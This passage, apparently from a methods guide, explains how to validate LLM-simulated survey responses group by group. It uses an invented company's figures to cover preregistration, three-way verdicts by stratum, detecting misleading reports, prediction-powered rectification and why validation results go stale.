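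Peng and colleagues found that the twins represented some groups better than others, but they make clear that this finding came from exploratory analyses. It is a good reason to plan tests by group in the next study, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test would have provided. Neither study, nor the one by Shao and colleagues, registered the test that the invented company needs, of whether the error in each group lies within a margin. The Baltimore study did correct for multiple comparisons across groups, but those comparisons concerned rankings.

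### When the model changes or the plan fails

Providers withdraw models, sometimes in the middle of a study. Shao and colleagues simulated group discussions, and the model they had registered for leading the discussions and labeling the facts became unavailable on the service they were using, so two of the planned comparisons have no results. The company should name a replacement model in its plan, or at least specify that an interrupted test counts as no verdict. It could also run the same prompts at the start and end of the study to check whether the model had changed.

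Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model isn't out when they register, researchers can't tune their prompts to it. Among the 20 models used in the paper, the median wait for the next release was about ten days.

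They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model had to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and a configuration counted as producing a false effect if it picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time. This happened in 44 combinations of model and configuration, and in 32 of them the same configuration did not produce the false effect on the next model. In the other task, this was true of 17 out of 23 combinations.

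These rates are less impressive than they look because each result in the diary task rested on about 100 pairs of days, so chance alone could easily push it past 53 percent. Roughly a quarter of all the combinations passed 53 percent, and about a quarter of those passed it again on the next model. Many of the false effects were therefore probably luck, and any fresh test would have removed them. The procedure also suits the company less well than it suits researchers who use a model as a measuring instrument, because the company has to know whether the particular model it will use is accurate. If that model passes, the next one still needs its own test.

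Some departures from the plan are unavoidable. Vaccaro considers them acceptable if the researcher discloses and justifies them, and suggests registering rules for foreseeable problems. The company should give the date of each change, say whether it had seen the results by then, and also report the original analysis if it can still run it.

A rule for handling a failed check is useful only if it requires the researchers to change something. Shao and colleagues registered a check that two models should agree on at least 85 percent of the labels in a pilot. The models agreed on 61.7 percent, and the registered rule allowed the researchers to keep the original labels. Later checks suggested that keeping them did little harm to most of the results, but a stricter rule would have required a better measure before the main study.

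### Reporting every defensible configuration

When there is no good reason to prefer one configuration, the researcher can list all the reasonable ones in advance, run them all, and report every result. Cummins recommends plotting the results in order of size, in a chart called a specification curve. Vaccaro adds that the researcher should state in the plan how to combine the results, for example by taking the average or the worst case.

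The invented company might register two models, three prompts and two sets of persona details, which makes twelve configurations. It would report the lowest and highest error in each group, and count a pass only if all twelve passed. If D's error ran from −15 to +6 points, the company couldn't tell whether its simulation was too strict or too lenient for newcomers. The company needs to report the range for each group because the range for everyone together might be only a few points.

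Checking whether results agree across configurations works only if researchers list the configurations before running them. Thomas and colleagues consider such checks inadequate on their own, and Vaccaro explains how they can mislead. A researcher who has tried many models can present three that agree, and the agreement will look like strong evidence. Even a complete list covers only the options that somebody thought of. The company will also use only one configuration, so it still has to choose one and test it on held-out people.

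### A registered margin can still be a bad margin

Preregistration stops a researcher from changing the plan to suit the results, but it doesn't make the plan good. When Shao and colleagues registered the margin of ±0.10 for their own experiments, the human results were already public. They had not yet thought of their no-effect check, which would have shown that predicting no effect passed all four registered comparisons.

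The margin of ±25 points is too generous for the invented company, and registering it would not change that. Before registering its plan, the company should calculate each group's precision floor and use its development data to check whether the baseline of 60 percent for everyone would pass. If the baseline would pass in a group, the company should state in the plan that a pass there will not count as evidence that the simulation has captured anything specific to that group.

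## Reporting results by stratum and acting on them

The invented simulation failed its equivalence test in groups C and D. A reader can't tell from that result alone whether the errors there are too large or the company asked too few people. A results table should therefore have three verdicts. The simulation passes in a group if the 90 percent interval for its error lies entirely inside the margin, and it fails if the interval lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the verdict is "cannot tell".

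| Stratum (all figures invented) | Human raters | Humans accept | Simulation accepts | Error and 90% interval (points) | Precision floor | Verdict at ±8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, daily users | 400 | 70% | 66% | −4 (−7.8 to −0.2) | 3.8 | Pass |
| B, weekly users | 300 | 60% | 62% | +2 (−2.7 to +6.7) | 4.7 | Pass |
| C, rare users | 200 | 50% | 61% | +11 (+5.2 to +16.8) | 5.8 | Cannot tell |
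| D, never used one | 100 | 40% | 28% | −12 (−20.1 to −3.9) | 8.1 | Cannot tell |
| D, aged under 25 | 0 | – | 35% | – | – | Cannot tell |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 (−2.5 to +2.5) | 2.5 | Pass |
| Worst stratum (D) | 100 | 40% | 28% | −12 (−20.1 to −3.9) | 8.1 | Cannot tell |

The simulation would fail only if the measured error exceeded 13.8 points in C or 16.1 in D. But if the company had asked 800 people from C and found the same 11-point error, the interval would run from 8.1 to 13.9 points and the simulation would fail.

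"Cannot tell" needs to be separate from "fail" because more raters could settle the question in group C or D but would be wasted on a group where the simulation has already failed. Kutzner and colleagues note that a subgroup with 30 human respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction. With 30 people and a margin of ±8 points, no simulation could pass, and one would fail only if its measured error exceeded about 23 points.

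A seller shouldn't benefit from asking too few people, so "cannot tell" must not count as permission to use the simulation. The invented company's registered rule already prevents this by allowing the simulation only for groups where it passes.

The row for people under 25 who have never used a chatbot has no human raters, but it stays in the table. The company merges this cell with the next age band when it calculates errors, as its plan requires. If it also deleted the row, a reader would assume that the result for D covered young people. Groups with empty cells tend to be the hardest to recruit, and the promise of access to such groups is one of the main attractions of simulation.

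### How bad the worst stratum looks by chance

The table shows the worst stratum's error next to the pooled error of zero because people would otherwise quote only the pooled error. But the largest of several noisy error estimates looks bad even when the simulation is perfect.

Suppose a company has 12 strata of 100 people, and half the people in each accept the replies. The human percentage in each stratum has a standard error of 5 points, so under the normal approximation it has about a 4.6 percent chance of missing the true value by 10 points or more. The chance that at least one of the 12 misses by that much is

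$$1-(1-0.046)^{12}\approx 0.43 .$$

A perfect simulation would therefore appear to be off by 10 points or more in at least one stratum in 43 percent of such studies. Its largest apparent error would typically be 9 or 10 points, or about 12 with 40 strata of the same size.

The company can calculate the equivalent figures for its own groups and print them under the table. With the company's four groups, a perfect simulation's worst error would typically be about 5 points, and it would reach 12 points in only about 1.5 percent of surveys. D's error is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, though chance may have enlarged it.

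### A checklist, and who wrote it

Kutzner and colleagues propose a 12-item checklist for reporting validation studies. Six of the items bear on strata or on who ran the comparison.

| Item | What to report | The invented company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Human benchmark | Source, date and size of the human data; effective number of people in each stratum; any correction using human answers | 1,000 raters, in groups of 400, 300, 200 and 100; no correction |
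| 4. Declared strata | A list made beforehand, with reasons, including intersections, people with minority opinions and hard-to-reach groups | Four levels of chatbot use, crossed with age; no stratum for minority opinions |
| 7. Subgroup results | Each stratum's result against its human reference band; the worst group beside the average; empty cells kept and flagged | The table above |
| 8. Variance ratio | Simulated variance divided by human variance in each stratum | 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for C, 0.4 for D |
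| 9. Invariance | For comparisons between groups, whether the questions measure the same thing in each | Not tested |
| 12. Independence | Who ran the validation, their ties to the system, and what they locked in advance | The company itself, which hopes to use the simulation |

The effective number of people in item 3 can be much lower than the number of interviews. If half of D's raters had three times the weight of the other half, the 100 raters would be equivalent to only 80 equally weighted raters, and the precision floor would rise from 8.1 to 9.0 points.

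The human reference band in item 7 is too wide to be a useful standard for small groups. Even D's 12-point error lies inside it. Elsewhere, Kutzner and colleagues also ask for a tolerance fixed in advance, which is the better standard.

All seven authors have financial ties to Artificial Societies, which sells simulations. Four are founders or employees, and the company paid for the working time of the other three. They disclose this and state that the company had no role in setting the criteria beyond its researchers' scientific work. Most of the checklist's items would expose a weak product, so it does not obviously favor a seller. However, the minimum for an assessable study is items 1, 2 and 7 (the first two cover the intended use and the kind of accuracy claimed), so a seller could meet it without disclosing its ties.

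### Misleading reports and how to spot them

The invented company could truthfully report that its simulation's average error across the four groups was 7.3 points, below its 8-point margin, even though the simulation passes in only two of them. If a report gives only an average over groups, the reader can multiply it by the number of groups to find the largest error any one group could have, which here is 29 points.

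The company could also cite a correlation of 0.84 between the human and simulated acceptance rates of the four groups. A correlation can be high even when the simulated rates are far from the human rates, so the reader should look for the percentages behind it.

Strata chosen after the fact are harder to detect. The company could, for example, reduce the reported error to 3.3 points by merging C and D. The best check is to compare the groups in the report with the registered list. Without a registered list, the warning signs are age bands with odd limits and groups that change from one table to the next.

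Some reports state that there were "no significant differences in any group" but omit the group sizes. If the report gives a 95 percent interval, the reader can recover the approximate size from half its width, $h$:

$$n\approx p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2 .$$

An interval from 30 to 50 percent, for example, implies a group of about 92 people. If a report gives neither group sizes nor intervals, the reader should treat every group as untested.

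### What to do when a group does not pass

The easiest response is to restrict the claim. The company could say that its simulation matches daily and weekly users to within 8 points on replies like those it tested. The pooled pass doesn't support a claim about users in general, because the pooled error depends on the mix of groups. If the chatbot's audience were 60 percent D, 20 percent C, and 10 percent each A and B, the same stratum errors would produce a pooled error of −5.2 points.

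Where the verdict is "cannot tell", the company can recruit more raters. The 335 or so calculated earlier would give a perfect simulation an 80 percent chance of passing in D. If the true error is −12 points, the company would need about 930 raters for an 80 percent chance of a clear fail. It should choose the sample size before recruiting anyone. If it tests the group, doubles the sample and tests again, a simulation whose error is exactly at the margin has about an 8 percent chance of passing at least one test, compared with 5 percent for a single test.

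The company can also change the simulation. It can use the raters who revealed the problem to develop a new version, but it needs different raters to test that version.

Finally, the company can keep the flawed simulation and use human answers to correct its estimates statistically, which is called rectification. This produces a trustworthy figure for a group, but the individual simulated answers remain as biased as before, as Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. A company that trains its chatbot on those individual answers would still be training it on D's false strictness.

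### Rectifying each group separately

The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The company needs simulated answers for the raters it actually asked and for a much larger pool of people from the same group whom it did not ask. For group $g$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}y_i+\lambda_g\left(\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{j=1}^{N_g}\tilde f_j-\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}f_i\right).$$

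Here $y_i$ is the answer of one of the $n_g$ human raters, $f_i$ is the simulated answer for that rater, and $\tilde f_j$ is the simulated answer for one of the $N_g$ other people. The weight $\lambda_g$ sets how much the simulated answers count. When $N_g$ is large, the best weight is the covariance of the human and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated answers.

Suppose 40 percent of D's 100 raters accept. Their twins accept 24 percent of the time, while the twins of a large pool of similar people accept 28 percent. This difference suggests that the company happened to recruit slightly strict raters. With a weight of 0.55, the estimate rises from 40 percent to 40 + 0.55 × (28 − 24) = 42.2 percent.

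The simulation's strictness does not affect this result. If every simulated rate were 12 points lower, the difference between 28 and 24 would be unchanged. This holds only if the company picks the raters at random from the same population as the pool, draws the replies in the same way, and has not tuned the simulation on the raters' answers.

The gain depends on the correlation $\rho_g$ between human and simulated answers within the group. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight the variance is

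$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_g)=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}\left(1-\rho_g^2\,\frac{N_g}{n_g+N_g}\right),$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the human answers. With an unlimited pool and a correlation of 0.5, D's 100 raters are worth 100 / (1 − 0.25), or about 133. With a pool of 1,000 they are worth about 129. For yes-or-no answers on both sides, Chen and colleagues add, no other unbiased large-sample method can extract more from the same predictions. The 133 is therefore a ceiling.

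At that ceiling, the 90 percent interval for D's acceptance rate extends 7.0 points on each side instead of 8.1. At a correlation of 0.2, the average in the digital-twin studies described earlier, 100 people plus the simulation would give only as much precision as 104 people alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, where it found that the gain in precision was equivalent to making the human sample about 1.5 times as large. That threshold is a correlation of 0.63, which is a lot to expect from simulated opinions.

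Gains from adding simulated responses to human data have been small in practice. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, the best weight for the simulation was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another, so it contributed nothing to those estimates. When every question had the same number of respondents, rectification reduced the average squared error by 3.6 percent in the first survey and 1.5 percent in the second. Moving respondents to the questions where the model was least informative raised the total reductions to 11.4 and 10.5 percent. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions.

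If the company wants one figure for the whole population, it can weight the four group estimates by population share. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that this usually gives a more precise overall estimate than applying one correction to the whole sample, especially when the model's bias or noise differs between strata. On a dataset of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the model's scores gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings would have given alone. The strata in that test were ten bands of the model's own scores, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with groups of people.

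Fisch and colleagues also derive the best way to divide human raters among the strata, which is in proportion to each stratum's population share multiplied by the standard deviation of what the simulation leaves unexplained. This rule minimizes the error of the overall estimate, not the error for each group. If the simulated answers were equally informative in all four invented groups, D would get only about 102 of the 1,000 raters. A company that needs a good estimate for D has to recruit more raters from D than the rule assigns. The intervals for small groups may also be unreliable, because their guarantees hold only for large samples.

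### Did rectification work within groups?

Krsteski and colleagues report that estimates from simulation alone missed the true average by 24 to 86 percent, and that rectification with 100 human answers reduced this bias to below 5 percent. They tested one question about daily calories from a US health survey and two questions from Pew Research Center's panel, about living standards and the Supreme Court.

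The 24 percent comes from a baseline that uses no language model. The four methods that used one had average biases of 35 to 86 percent before rectification and 2.8 to 5.4 percent after it. The average weights on the simulated answers were only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the rectified estimate is close to a plain average of the 100 human answers. Most of the bias therefore disappeared because human answers replaced simulated ones. The best gain in precision was equivalent to 14 extra people. Giving the simulation full weight instead made the estimates less precise, on average, than the human answers alone.

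Krsteski and colleagues checked subgroups only for the calorie question, with one fine-tuned model, and they applied a single correction to everyone. The bias fell in six of the seven groups. For women it rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent, and it remained above 5 percent for men (8.7) and for households with incomes of $100,000 or more (5.5). These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the bias is within 5 percent for subpopulations too.

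A single correction helps every group only when their errors are in the same direction. In the invented case, the pooled error is zero, so shifting all the simulated answers by it would leave D's 12-point error unchanged. Krsteski and colleagues leave correction by group to future work and warn that a global correction can pull minority groups towards the majority's pattern.

Kutzner and colleagues cite the fall below 5 percent when they advise researchers to use scarce human answers for rectification. They also write that the guarantee covers corrected subgroup estimates. In theory, it does if the researcher corrects each group's estimate with answers from its own members, but Krsteski and colleagues did not test this.

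### Can validation ever justify replacing people?

Hullman and colleagues argue that a language model's agreement with people in past comparisons cannot justify replacing people with the model in a new study meant to test a hypothesis. They draw on Ludwig and colleagues, who set out two conditions under which substitution would be safe.

The model must not have been trained on the kind of material the researcher wants to generalize to, because it could otherwise have memorized the answers. Developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish their training data, so a researcher usually can't rule this out.

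The model's errors must also leave the quantity of interest unchanged, which is a stricter requirement than being small. Even small errors can bias an estimate if they vary with people's characteristics, as the gaps between groups showed earlier. Hullman and colleagues cite an example in which labels that were 90 percent accurate gave a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. They observe that a researcher who could be sure the errors met this requirement would no longer need the simulation.

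Comparing results by group partly answers this objection, because it measures whether the error varies with the attribute that defines the groups, but it covers only the attributes the researcher tested. Hullman and colleagues also describe a way to deal with memorized material. If the company lists all the replies it will ever want judged and tests a random sample of them, the sample gives a fair estimate of the simulation's accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has already seen some of the replies. This method does not work for a company whose chatbot keeps producing new replies, because the company cannot list them all in advance.

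Hullman and colleagues accept in principle the common argument that exploratory uses need less evidence because people will check the simulated results, but they doubt that simulations are a good way to choose what to check. In one comparison with 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose a researcher uses a model with both of those rates to screen 100 ideas, 10 of which are right. The simulation would show effects for about 83 ideas, of which 8 are right, so choosing from them is no better than picking ideas at random.

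Even for exploratory use, Kutzner and colleagues want a simulation's averages, spread and sensitivity to question wording to fall within the human range in every relevant group. When simulations substitute for human responses, they also want evidence on relationships between answers and on treatment effects, plus human data for calibration. For predictions, they want evidence of what people in each group actually do.

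Their exploratory standard seems too strict when people will check every result. The invented company could reasonably use its simulation to pick out replies that newcomers might reject, then show those replies to real newcomers. The simulation's strictness towards D would lead to some extra checking. A reply that the simulation wrongly accepts for D is a bigger danger, because nobody would check it. The company can guard against this by also showing newcomers a random sample of the accepted replies.

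### When a result expires

People change, so the human data in a comparison goes out of date. If half of the people in D start using chatbots, those who remain in D may be more suspicious of chatbots than the original group was, and the old 40 percent would no longer describe them.

Any change to the configuration, including a new model version, immediately invalidates the result. Kutzner and colleagues warn that validation results go out of date quickly because providers update models without notice. The pooled figure may not reveal the effect of an update. Suppose an update lowers the simulated acceptance rate in stratum A from 66 to 65 percent and raises it in stratum D from 28 to 32 percent. The pooled figure stays at 60 percent, but the interval for A now extends to −8.8 points, so the simulation no longer passes in that stratum.

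The company can first check the new version without collecting new ratings, by running it on the old replies and comparing the results, group by group, with the existing human answers. That check is less convincing if the company has published those answers, because the new model may have been trained on them, so the company should keep some replies and their ratings private. If the new version will judge new kinds of replies, the company also needs new raters. The company should repeat the first check on a fixed schedule to catch unannounced updates.
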